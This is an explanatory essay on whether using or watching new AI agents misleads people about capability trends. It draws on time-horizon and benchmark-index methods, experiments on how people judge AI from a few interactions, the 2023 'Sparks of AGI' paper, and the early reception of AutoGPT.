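# Do hands-on experiences with new AI agents mislead people about capability trends?

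## What hands-on use, benchmarks and deployment data each measure

People often judge how fast artificial intelligence is advancing by trying the newest system themselves, and their conclusions do not always match what researchers measure. In the essay *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) mentions that a few people had told him "we don't code by hand anymore". Yet the time horizon, the best-known measure of AI coding ability, stayed on its existing trend during the months when that change took hold. The users may have noticed something the measure does not capture. Or, as Lewis suggests, earlier models may already have been good enough, and products and working habits took a while to catch up. In that case the users' experience was real, but it was poor evidence that the technology had just improved sharply.

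Several times between 2023 and 2026, someone used or watched a new AI system and announced that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived or was close. These episodes are test cases for whether using a new AI agent misleads people about how fast AI is improving. AGI means, roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. There is no agreed test for it, which is probably one reason personal experience counts for so much in arguments about it.

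### Using, watching and testing

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. It consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and feeds the results back to it. A company can therefore improve an agent without changing the model, and a user who notices the improvement cannot easily tell whether it came from the model or the scaffold.

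A hands-on impression is a judgement of a system's ability that someone forms by using it. It is realistic because the user brings a real problem, with its full context, and sees where the agent goes wrong. The user does not see other people's work, the tasks that never seemed worth trying, or how the same work would have gone without AI. In an early-2025 trial, people overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

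Viewers of a demonstration don't choose the task, and the presenter may show only the best of several attempts. A demonstration can establish that a system did something once, but it provides very little evidence of how often the system would do it again.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In its comparison of the main sources of evidence on AI, METR says that benchmarks are standardised and easy to repeat, but worries that scores may overstate what the same systems do outside the test. This is partly because benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade. Those tasks are mostly verifiable, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests, and developers can train models directly on similar ones. Choosing more realistic subject matter only partly solves the problem. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews three benchmarks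 built from paid digital work. Brand and Burnham expect progress on these benchmarks to accompany real usefulness, but the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores would not mean AI could do the jobs from end to end.

Deployment evidence is data on what AI achieves in real work, such as completion rates, time taken or output. METR notes that there is a great deal of it and that it covers a far wider range of tasks than any benchmark. However, it suffers from selection bias, since people tend to give AI the tasks they expect it to do well. Researchers can address this with a controlled trial, in which they choose at random who may use AI, or on which tasks. Trials are expensive and may become more so as AI improves, because someone has to do the comparison work without AI, which will take longer relative to working with it. Surveys are cheap, and researchers can run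 them inside AI companies where a trial would be hard to arrange, but respondents must estimate how their work would have gone without AI, which people do badly.

### Level and trend

The capability level is what a system can do at a given time. The capability trend is how fast that level changes. A person can be wrong about one and right about the other.

An engineer may overrate her agents because she gives them credit for code that she later has to repair. If she overrates them by the same margin every year, her estimates of their capability will be too high, but her estimate of the yearly change will still be right because the margin cancels out. She gets the trend wrong only if the margin changes, for example because she starts checking the code more carefully.

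One encounter with a new system, however vivid, is evidence of how capable that system is now. To infer a trend, the user has to compare it with an earlier impression, usually from memory, of an older system doing different work. Someone who last tried an agent two years ago may mistake two years of steady progress for a sudden leap.

### When the user's tasks change

A little arithmetic shows how far a change of tasks can distort the comparison. Treat an impression as an average of success rates. For each kind of task, p is the share of attempts that succeed and w is the weight the task has in the user's mind, with the weights adding up to 1. The impression is then Σ wp. If 1 marks the old model and 2 the new one,

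change in impression = Σ w1(p2 − p1) + Σ (w2 − w1)p2

The first sum is the model's improvement, counted on the old mix of tasks. The second is the effect of the user's having changed what she attempts. Suppose the new model is better at everything, and she responds by giving it harder work:

| | Success, old model | Success, new model | Share of tasks before | Share of tasks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
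| Easy tasks | 0.8 | 0.9 | 50% | 20% |
| Hard tasks | 0.2 | 0.3 | 50% | 80% |

Her first impression is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50. Her second is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. The model improved by 0.10 on both kinds of task, so the first sum is 0.10. The second sum is −0.18, so her impression falls by 0.08, and she could report in good faith that the new model is worse.

The same mechanism can push an impression upward. If the old model stays the same but the user learns what it is good at, and so moves from an even mix of easy and hard tasks to 80% easy ones, her impression rises from 0.50 to 0.68. METR (2026) provides some evidence that people do shift in this direction, reporting in February that some developers were choosing different types of task once they had agents, favoring what AI does well. The weights also need not match how often a user tries each task, so one astonishing success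 may count for more than a week of routine failures.

METR found a similar problem in studies of uplift, the change in a person's speed or value of output that access to AI causes. In a May note on task substitution, METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between documents and code changes, each of which takes an hour. If AI halves the time for code changes but not documents, and she still splits her day equally, she produces four documents and eight code changes. Her old day's work would take six hours with AI, an uplift of 33%, while her new day's work would have taken twelve hours without it, an uplift of 50%. Under simplifying assumptions, the gain in value lies between the two. If AI instead cuts the time for a code change from five hours to one, the two figures are 67% and 200%. An engineer who estimates how long today's output would once have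 taken is calculating the higher figure, and some of that output may be work she would never have thought worth doing before. Answers to METR's 2026 survey of 349 technical workers are consistent with this: the median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, while the median reported gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question.

A benchmark holds its tasks fixed, so changes in the mix of tasks can't affect the score. However, the designer decides how much each task counts, and those weights may be very different from any user's. In real deployments, the tasks can change along with the agents. If a company's agents finished 60% of their jobs both last year and this year, they may still have improved, because staff may have been giving them harder jobs.

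### How a time horizon is computed

Success rates on a fixed set of tasks stop being informative once models pass nearly all of them. The time horizon is meant to avoid this problem. It is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, began with 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging from one second of human work to 30 hours. They timed skilled people on most of them and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which keeps one very slow worker from dominating the figure. For 21 tasks they relied on estimates. Each agent then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers marked every attempt as a pass or a fail. To each agent's results they fitted the curve

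probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

where t is the human time for the task and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. The fit yields two numbers for each agent. One is β, which governs how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The other is h, the 50% horizon: when t equals h the bracket is zero and the curve gives exactly one half. The 80% horizon follows as h × (1/4)^(1/β), and in the 2025 data it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

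GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of 2 seconds, while OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the horizon against release date and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They trust this slope more than the figure for any single model. If the sampled tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon is overestimated by a similar factor, and the slope hardly changes.

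Horizon estimates for single models are very uncertain. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. The statistical model can also assign a shorter horizon to a better record. In a March analysis, METR (2026) altered the data so that the later Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. This record was strictly better than its real one, but its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. Measurements from that task suite became unreliable above 16 hours. METR introduced longer tasks in November 2026, and recent models now have horizons of about a working week, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

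A two-hour horizon does not mean, as people often assume, that an agent can work alone for two hours or do anything a colleague does in two hours. METR times people who come to each task without background, like a new hire, so a worker who knows the project would be faster. Horizons also differ by field, and METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software. Even within software, results vary from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks of roughly that length, the agent succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Two users who each tried a few such tasks could honestly reach opposite opinions of the agent.

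### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A capability index combines many benchmarks into a single score. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, uses 41. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) explains the method, which resembles how examiners compare pupils who took different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score is σ(α(C − D)), so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The method finds the values of C, D and α that best fit the known scores, which in the paper were 1,324 scores from 179 models.

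Ho and colleagues say that no single number captures what a model can do. Claude models scored above the index's predictions on a coding benchmark and below them on one that involves images, so a programmer and a designer could reasonably disagree about which model is best. Still, the index's rankings broadly matched users' experience, and its scores correlated closely with the logarithm of the time horizon (R² of 0.85).

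Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, but Lewis disputes this.

### Whether anyone can measure a leap

You can only call a new model a big leap, or say that progress is speeding up or stalling, if you have a scale on which each extra unit stands for the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius stands for the same rise in temperature. Lewis argues that AI capability has no such scale. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths. A loose link between the test and the ability is enough to justify that conclusion, but the score would have to be almost identical with the ability to justify saying that the first pupil is 50% better.

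The worked example above has the same difficulty. The model's 0.10 gain on easy tasks halved its failures, while its 0.10 gain on hard tasks raised its successes by half. Which gain is the larger advance depends on what the tasks are for. In an autopilot, the last fraction of a per cent of reliability may be all that matters, whereas in scientific research, a system that succeeds occasionally could already be transformative.

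Lewis argues that the index avoids this problem only by assumption, because the chosen S-curve, a logistic, fixes the size of the gaps between models. Other curves fit about as well. A straight line cut off at the top and bottom had an R² of 0.868, against 0.864 for the logistic. On the index, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but many users had found the later step less impressive. Ho and colleagues thought that the many releases in between might have made the later change feel gradual, or that the data on early models were too thin. Lewis answers that the index's gaps were never guaranteed to match impressiveness. If he is right, this mismatch is not evidence against either the users' judgement or the index.

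Hours have the advantage of being equal units that start from a true zero, but treating hours of task length as units of capability has a strange implication. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so the gain from that one version change would exceed all the progress in AI before it. Lewis suspects that the exponential curve partly reflects how people work, because the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. On a logarithmic scale, the curve becomes a fairly straight line, much like the index.

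In the discussion under the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, one reader said that basically everyone working on the metrics agrees with Lewis. Another argued that the index and the time horizon express the same thing in different units.

The best reply is that much of what people want to know does not require a unit of capability. Lewis grants that rankings roughly work, and that people can sometimes tell a very large gap from a small one. Task lengths are more definite, since going from 2-second tasks to 110-minute tasks in six years is a change in what AI can finish, however one defines intelligence. In METR's January note, one of the original paper's main authors defends the time horizon on these grounds, giving up on precision for individual models but standing by the long-run slope on software and research tasks, where the horizons span several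 orders of magnitude.

That defence works less well for short-term changes of pace. The index and the time horizon both appear to speed up in 2024, and so seem to confirm each other, but Lewis points out that the tests were changing around then. New benchmarks had begun to concentrate on the kind of reasoning the new models were built for, and models were moving from METR's set of very short tasks to its set of longer ones. If scores on the longer tasks are more sensitive to small differences in ability, steady progress would look like acceleration. He calls his evidence far from conclusive, but the possibility weakens any claim of acceleration that rests on a change of that size. A user who says that a new agent finished a job its predecessor could not is only ranking two systems on one task, and may well be right. To claim that progress has doubled in speed, the user would need a stated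 scale and several earlier points on it.

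## Experiments on how people judge an AI from a few interactions

A user who sees a new agent finish a job that its predecessor could not has learned about only that job. Most people nevertheless assume that the agent can also do similar jobs, and perhaps some that are not very similar, and they use that assumption to decide what to give it next. Several experiments have isolated this inference from what an agent has done to what else it can do.

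### From one answer to another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, study how people use what they have seen a model get right or wrong to judge how likely it is to answer another question correctly. They call this the human generalization function. To measure it, they showed online participants a question and asked how likely a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, was to get it right. The participants then saw a model's answer to a different question, without being told which model it was, and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these before-and-after judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, on subjects from law to arithmetic.

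In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most people did not revise their estimates, so the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that were likely to change people's minds and concentrated the survey on those. People's revisions were fairly predictable. Given one pair that changed minds and one that did not, BERT could tell which was which 81% of the time. It predicted a revision in 46% of cases after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, seeing a model get a simple question about colour wrong made people doubt its ability in chemistry, while seeing it answer correctly did little to raise their confidence.

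If people generalise wrongly, a more capable model can give them worse results. This can't happen on a benchmark, where a model that answers everything its rival can answer, and more, always scores at least as high. But users choose their own questions. Vafa and colleagues write a user's success rate as

Σ h(x|f) t(x, f(x))

where t is 1 if model f answers question x correctly and 0 if it does not, and h is the share of the user's questions that are x. Because h depends on f, changing the model also changes what people ask.

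Their example compares a model that can only do arithmetic with one that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. People soon learn to give the first model only arithmetic, so all its answers are right. When they see the second model solve advanced calculus, they conclude that it is good at mathematics and give it all three kinds of question. If the three kinds are equally common, a third of its answers will be wrong. Its users still get twice as many correct answers as users of the arithmetic model, so they are worse off only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

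Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight models, comparing each model's real answers with the beliefs that BERT predicted people would hold after seeing one other answer. For users who rely on a model whenever they think it is more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, scoring 0.569 against 0.466 for the much smaller Alpaca. For users who insist on 99% confidence, GPT-4 came last, at 0.379 against Alpaca's 0.392. At that threshold the score depends almost entirely on wrong answers, so it is close to the average doubt people would have had about the questions the model got wrong. GPT-4's lower score means that its mistakes came slightly more often on questions people expected it to get right. However, the gap is small and comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions and predicted beliefs. The experiment is much stronger evidence that people generalise in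 regular ways than that better models mislead them.

Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a similar conclusion with a mathematical model of a worker who can either put more effort into each project or take on more projects. If she overrates the AI, she puts too little effort into each project, and over some range of sizes a larger AI lowers her total output. If she underrates it, her output still rises with the AI's size, but more slowly. They did not test the model on people.

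### Expecting an AI to be good at everything

In January 2023, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues asked 203 American online workers to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics (*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, 2023). After each set, participants estimated their own score and their partner's, which was either an AI or another person. The researchers had picked AI systems about as accurate as the human partners in each subject.

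A third of the participants never learned how their partner had done. On average, they thought another person would get 0.8 more questions right per set than they did themselves, and that an AI would get 3.0 more. The rest saw the true scores after each set and adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets, then slowly. Even at the end, they rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 questions higher than human partners with nearly the same record.

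Kelly and colleagues analysed these estimates with item response theory, a method from educational testing that, like the capability index, infers abilities and difficulties from scores. They applied it to the scores participants expected their partner to get, so the abilities it inferred were the ones participants perceived. A version with a separate ability for each subject fitted better than one with a single ability, so participants did notice strengths and weaknesses. But they expected an AI's abilities to be much more correlated than another person's, although the real abilities were about equally correlated in both. When a weak AI partner disappointed them, they lowered their estimates in all four subjects, including video games and mathematics, where they had been underrating it.

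People have some reason to expect that an AI that does well on one task will do well on others. Across many models, scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, and a capability index would make little sense if they didn't. But this pattern is little help in predicting where a particular model will fail.

People's opinions of an AI also carry over between different tasks. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. Participants did ten trials of each task and saw the correct answer each time. If someone's opinion of the assistant was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their expectation at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues argue that a rational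 user would start afresh with each task, but that seems too strict, since some of what people learn about an assistant on one task probably applies to the next.

### Easy mistakes and hard successes

People can also underrate an AI, and Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, trace both errors to the same habit. They argue that people assume an AI finds the same things difficult as humans do. Suppose you think someone is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics. Strong people solve 95% of easy problems and 50% of hard ones, while weak people solve 70% and 10%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

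| What you see | Chance the person is strong |
|---|---|
| Fails an easy problem | 14% |
| Fails a hard problem | 36% |
| Solves an easy problem | 58% |
| Solves a hard problem | 83% |

When you are judging a person, the most informative results are failures on easy problems and successes on hard ones. Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 school mathematics problems to the version of ChatGPT available in August 2023. It solved 82% of them, and it did no worse on the problems people find hard. Participants still expected it to do worse on those, but their predictions fell with difficulty only half as steeply as when they predicted another person's results. They also marked it down more for failing easy problems, and up more for solving hard ones.

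In a further experiment, participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to an AI or to a person, and saw whether their choice succeeded. The AI solved 66% of easy and hard problems alike, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard ones. 34% of participants ended up giving every problem to the AI when it had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box".

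To study underrating, Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. The mistaken answers were all equally useless, but only some misunderstood the question in a way that a person might. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice about where to install it is an understandable mistake, whereas advice about baby food is a strange one. The strange mistakes reduced parents' belief in Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the understandable ones did. When then offered a link to Dewey or a link to parenting articles, 39% of parents who had seen strange mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 49% of those who had seen understandable ones. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so some parents passed up a good tool because of rare mistakes that seemed stupid.

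People assume that AI shares their preferences, as well as their difficulties with particular tasks. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. Their predictions were closer to what people choose than to what GPT-4o chose.

### Whether one mistake is enough

Psychologists were studying harsh reactions to machine errors well before chatbots. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do, and let them stake their pay on either a statistical model or a human forecaster. People who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less willing to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human.

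Later experiments give more mixed results. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool attempting ten diagrams and failing at one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, whereas the expected rewards at those failure rates were 45, 35 and 25 cents. Participants were wary of the tool even after one failure, but further failures lowered their bids by less than the failure rates warranted.

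Failures on easy diagrams reduced bids by only about a cent more than failures on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This counts against Dreyfuss and Raux, although failures on easy diagrams did lower participants' stated expectations of AI in general more than failures on hard ones. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may tolerate an odd pattern of mistakes if they can see the pattern clearly.

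Biswas and colleagues also found that people reacted too little. After each success or failure, participants changed their opinion in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. This doesn't necessarily contradict the parenting experiment, because people can be slow to learn from ordinary results and still overreact to a bizarre one.

People also do not necessarily punish an AI more than a human. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) had people bet on whether share-price forecasts would be right, told them how well they had bet, and let them choose an AI or a human forecaster for a last round. Of those who had bet on an AI's forecasts, 65% stayed with AI after good news and 47% after bad news. Of those who had bet on human forecasts, 25% stayed with a human after good news and 12% after bad news. The effect of the news did not differ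 detectably between the two groups, and overall most participants chose an AI whether the news was good or bad. However, the news was about the participants' own bets, not directly about the forecaster.

The timing of failures may also matter. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research and reports that people who meet a system's weaknesses early go on to underestimate it. The paper's own interviews with 20 people using Microsoft's Copilot suggest one reason this doesn't always happen. Users often blamed themselves for writing a poor prompt, and a failure does not lower someone's opinion of an AI if they think it was their own fault.

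### What people hear before they start

Most people have heard about a new model before they try it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested whether publicity still affects their opinion of the model after they have used it. Each of 162 participants used one of six models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They first read a page that either described the model accurately or falsely presented it as a better or worse one from the same company. They then used the model for three tasks: reproducing a picture, writing a message to apply for a sales job and inventing funny acronyms.

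Before they began, people who thought they had a better model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, against 4.79 for people who thought they had a worse one. Using the model narrowed this gap but did not close it. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people really had, not on how it was described. The quality of someone's work did not predict how their opinion of the model changed. Whether the model had met their expectations and whether they had become more confident in working with it were better predictors. Opinions can differ from results in other ways too. For example, developers can misjudge how much faster AI makes them.

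Tasks required as little as five minutes each, so the effect of the publicity might fade over weeks of use. The link with expectations is weaker evidence than the effect of the descriptions, because only the descriptions were assigned at random. Still, prior experience with chatbots did not detectably protect participants from the effect of the publicity. Some users may well experience a modest update as a breakthrough if a company advertises it as one.

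### Memorable cases

In these experiments the researchers chose what participants saw, but in ordinary life people rely on what they remember. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which they called the availability heuristic. In one experiment, they played people a list of 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and most listeners thought the list contained more women. The heuristic usually works, because common things are easier to remember, but it fails when something is memorable for another reason. For example, a user may overestimate how often her agent succeeds because she remembers the afternoon it rebuilt her website and forgets a dozen dull failures.

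Taylor and Thompson (1982), in *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect*, reviewed the experiments and found little evidence that vivid information persuades people more than dull information does. Colourful language and pictures usually made a message no more persuasive. Individual case histories often influenced people more than statistics did, but Taylor and Thompson doubted that vividness was the cause, since people tend to neglect statistics anyway. They thought vividness might matter mainly when several things compete for someone's attention.

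Later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, have not supported the simple claim that stories persuade people more than statistics do. Allen and Preiss (1997), in *Comparing the Persuasiveness of Narrative and Statistical Evidence Using Meta-Analysis*, found statistics slightly more persuasive. Freling and colleagues (2020), in *When Poignant Stories Outweigh Cold Hard Facts*, found that statistics were more persuasive when people were not very emotionally engaged, but anecdotes were more persuasive when the subject was a severe threat or affected them personally. Anecdotes may therefore be more persuasive to people who expect AI to change their own jobs, and vividness could also affect how much they worry about the technology's risks. But this research mostly concerns messages that people read or hear, so it applies better to demonstrations and other people's stories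 than to someone's own work with an agent.

The most famous example of people reading too much into a short encounter is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. It imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning the user's sentences into questions. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build the program, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Some psychiatrists thought it could develop into automatic therapy, and other people believed it had solved the general problem of getting computers to understand language. Weizenbaum did not count how many users reacted this way, so his account doesn't show how common the mistake was. *Position* (2024), a paper criticising claims that AI systems have reached AGI, argues that AI experts are also liable to see human qualities in machines.

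### Beliefs about progress

Almost all of this evidence concerns how good people think a system is, rather than how fast they think AI is improving. The betting experiment by Herold and colleagues comes closest to testing the latter. They showed 900 people strings of eight successes and failures, and asked them to bet on whether the next result would be a success. They told different groups that the same strings came from an AI, a human forecaster or dice. Some strings were mirror images of each other, such as 00000101 and 10100000, where 1 is a success. People who took late successes as a sign of improvement should have been more willing to bet on a success after 00000101. For the AI and the human, the number of successes mattered a great deal, but their order made almost no difference on average. The order mattered only for dice, where people expected recent results to reverse.

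So people do not automatically project a short run of success into the future. However, participants knew that the same AI model had made all eight forecasts in a string, which gave them little reason to expect improvement. Someone who tries a new agent is instead comparing it with an older system she used months ago. None of these experiments followed people from one model to its successor, or asked what they expected a year later. The experiments used chatbots, scripted answers or single predictions, and none used an agent working for hours on a real project.

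The experiments suggest how misjudging the capability of individual models could lead people to misjudge the trend, if the size of the error changes from one model to the next. If people put too much weight on silly mistakes, a new model that stops making them will seem to have improved more than it has. A model that is better overall but makes one ridiculous mistake in its first week could seem worse than its predecessor.

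## GPT-4 in 2023 and the paper that saw sparks of AGI

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. By then, researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had spent several months using an unfinished version. Later that month they published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, arguing that GPT-4 showed the first signs of AGI. The Decoder reported that they considered the model only a first step towards more general systems.

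The lead author, Sébastien Bubeck, described the work that month on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023). He said that AGI had seemed an "unachievable dream" before he used GPT-4, but that afterwards he thought of general intelligence as something concrete he had seen.

### The unicorn and the job interviews

Bubeck's group first tested GPT-4 with mathematical puzzles and questions about poetry. It did well, but they kept wondering whether it was repeating something from the internet. Then one night Bubeck, whose three-year-old daughter loved unicorns, asked it to draw one in TikZ, a language for making diagrams in scientific papers. GPT-4 had to write code that placed lines and shapes so that the head, horn, legs and tail were in sensible positions.

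The drawing was abstract and imperfect but recognisably a unicorn. Bubeck was confident that nobody had ever put a TikZ unicorn online, and said further experiments confirmed that GPT-4 had drawn it without copying. He concluded that GPT-4 understood what a unicorn is. The drawing is good evidence that GPT-4 could combine what it had learned about animals with what it had learned about code, but it is harder to say whether that amounts to understanding.

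The group also gave GPT-4 mock interviews for software engineering jobs at Amazon, Google and Meta. It passed them all, and on the Amazon one it outscored every human user of the practice website. Bubeck warned that this didn't mean Amazon could hire it. The interviews were designed for people, so they don't test whether a candidate will remember today's work tomorrow, and GPT-4 would not. Yet in the same conversation he called GPT-4 "absolutely superhuman at coding", a much stronger claim than a set of interview questions can support.

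### Why the authors improvised

Researchers usually evaluated models by running them on benchmarks. Bubeck thought benchmarks had become almost irrelevant, mainly because GPT-4's training data might have included the questions and answers. His example was BIG-bench, a large collection of tests organised by Google. Its creators had put a distinctive code in the files to help reveal whether a model had trained on them, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code. Bubeck inferred that the training data had included all of BIG-bench. The evidence shows only that the data included some copy of the code, but that is enough to make GPT-4's BIG-bench scores hard to trust.

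He also said that the existing benchmarks were too easy for GPT-4 and neglected what interested him most, such as creativity, conversation and tool use. A film review, for instance, is hard to score by a fixed rule, because a good review may look nothing like the reference answer. His group therefore invented difficult questions that they did not expect to find online, and followed up on the answers.

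These are good reasons to distrust the benchmarks of early 2023, but improvised questions have problems too. The questioner decides when to stop, which follow-up to ask and which answers to publish. Practice questions for coding interviews are also widely available online, so memorisation is a greater worry for them than for the unicorn. Within months, other researchers instead wrote new tasks, fixed the scoring in advance and ran every model on all of them.

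### The failures they recorded

Bubeck was frank about GPT-4's weaknesses, and his favourite example was about planning. Suppose you ask GPT-4 to change one digit in 3 × 7 + 21 × 27, which equals 588, to make the total 642. A person would try different digits and find that replacing 21 with 23 adds two more 27s, which is the 54 required. GPT-4 produces its answer one word at a time, and according to Bubeck it would name a digit more or less at random before working out the consequences. Any mistake then became part of the text it was continuing, and it made further mistakes to justify the first.

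GPT-4 also made errors in simple addition and invented facts. It gave the wrong gate for the McDonald's at Seattle's airport. It could not remember earlier conversations or easily learn new concepts, and Bubeck said it would need both abilities to count as AGI in the full sense. He accepted his interviewer's phrase "lowercase" AGI for its existing abilities. He added that it could not yet discover anything new, and suggested that proving theorems beyond the reach of human mathematicians would be an unambiguous test.

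### What the critics said

Some researchers objected to the paper's form as much as its conclusion. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University suggested it was a public relations pitch disguised as research, according to WinBuzzer (2023). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has persistently criticized claims about language models, called it a press release masquerading as science, in a post quoted in lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024). Microsoft had a commercial interest in GPT-4, which it had just built into its search engine, but we can't infer from that whether the examples were representative.

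The critics had a strong case on that question. Readers saw examples the authors had chosen, and Ece Kamar, one of the authors, conceded that the behaviours were "not always consistent". Outsiders could not measure the inconsistency because they had access only to the finished GPT-4. If someone asked the public version for a unicorn and got a worse drawing than the one in the paper, they could not tell whether the original had been lucky or the model had changed.

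Marcus also complained that the claim was open to any interpretation, and asked whether a calculator might count as an early, incomplete AGI too. Columbia Engineering also criticized the lack of a concrete definition. Bubeck answered that nobody has a good definition of intelligence, and that a second example of it, very different from our own, might help us find one. He rejected the idea that AGI must cope with every environment or act optimally, since people do neither. His position is reasonable, but it makes "sparks of AGI" almost impossible to refute. His more specific statements about planning, memory and new theorems were much easier to check, and have held up better.

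### AutoGPT

The Microsoft group had mostly tested GPT-4 in conversation, where a person reads each answer and decides what to do next. Within weeks, programmers were trying to do without that person. The developer Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT, which turned GPT-4 into an agent. The user stated a goal, GPT-4 generated a step, and the program carried it out, perhaps by searching the web, then fed the result back to GPT-4 to generate the next step. A similar program, BabyAGI, appeared around the same time. But the investor Nathan Benaich told Fortune (2023) that autonomous agents were still in their "early days".

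The project's own description, in Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, was less cautious, promising that the program would "autonomously achieve whatever goal you set". Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain* reported that by 21 April, less than a month after its launch, more than 100,000 people had starred the project on GitHub, the website where programmers share code. A star is a bookmark that takes one click, so the count measured interest and did not show that AutoGPT had completed anyone's work.

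Some users expected a great deal from AutoGPT. Joshua Browder, who runs the legal services company DoNotPay, announced that he had given it access to his bank account, financial statements and email, and that he was $217.85 better off so far. New Atlas' *The insane promise* pointed out that the announcement was also good marketing for Browder, whose company was building its own product.

Others ran the program and saw it get stuck in loops. The history of AutoGPT on Kris Yotam's wiki describes it repeating the same subtask endlessly, apparently because it didn't keep track of what it had already done. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, blamed the limited amount of text GPT-4 could process at once. Avram Piltch, a technology journalist, wrote that AutoGPT might be "too autonomous to be useful".

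Xiao (2023), in *Auto-GPT Unmasked*, called AutoGPT unsuitable for real-world use as early as 13 April, though he was writing on the blog of a company that sells AI tools. Chen, in *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, noted that the impressive demonstrations were cherry-picked and argued that agents were better at planning than at acting reliably. So hands-on use did not simply mislead people in 2023. Much of the excitement came from demonstrations and promises, and people who tried to get work out of AutoGPT were often the ones who corrected it.

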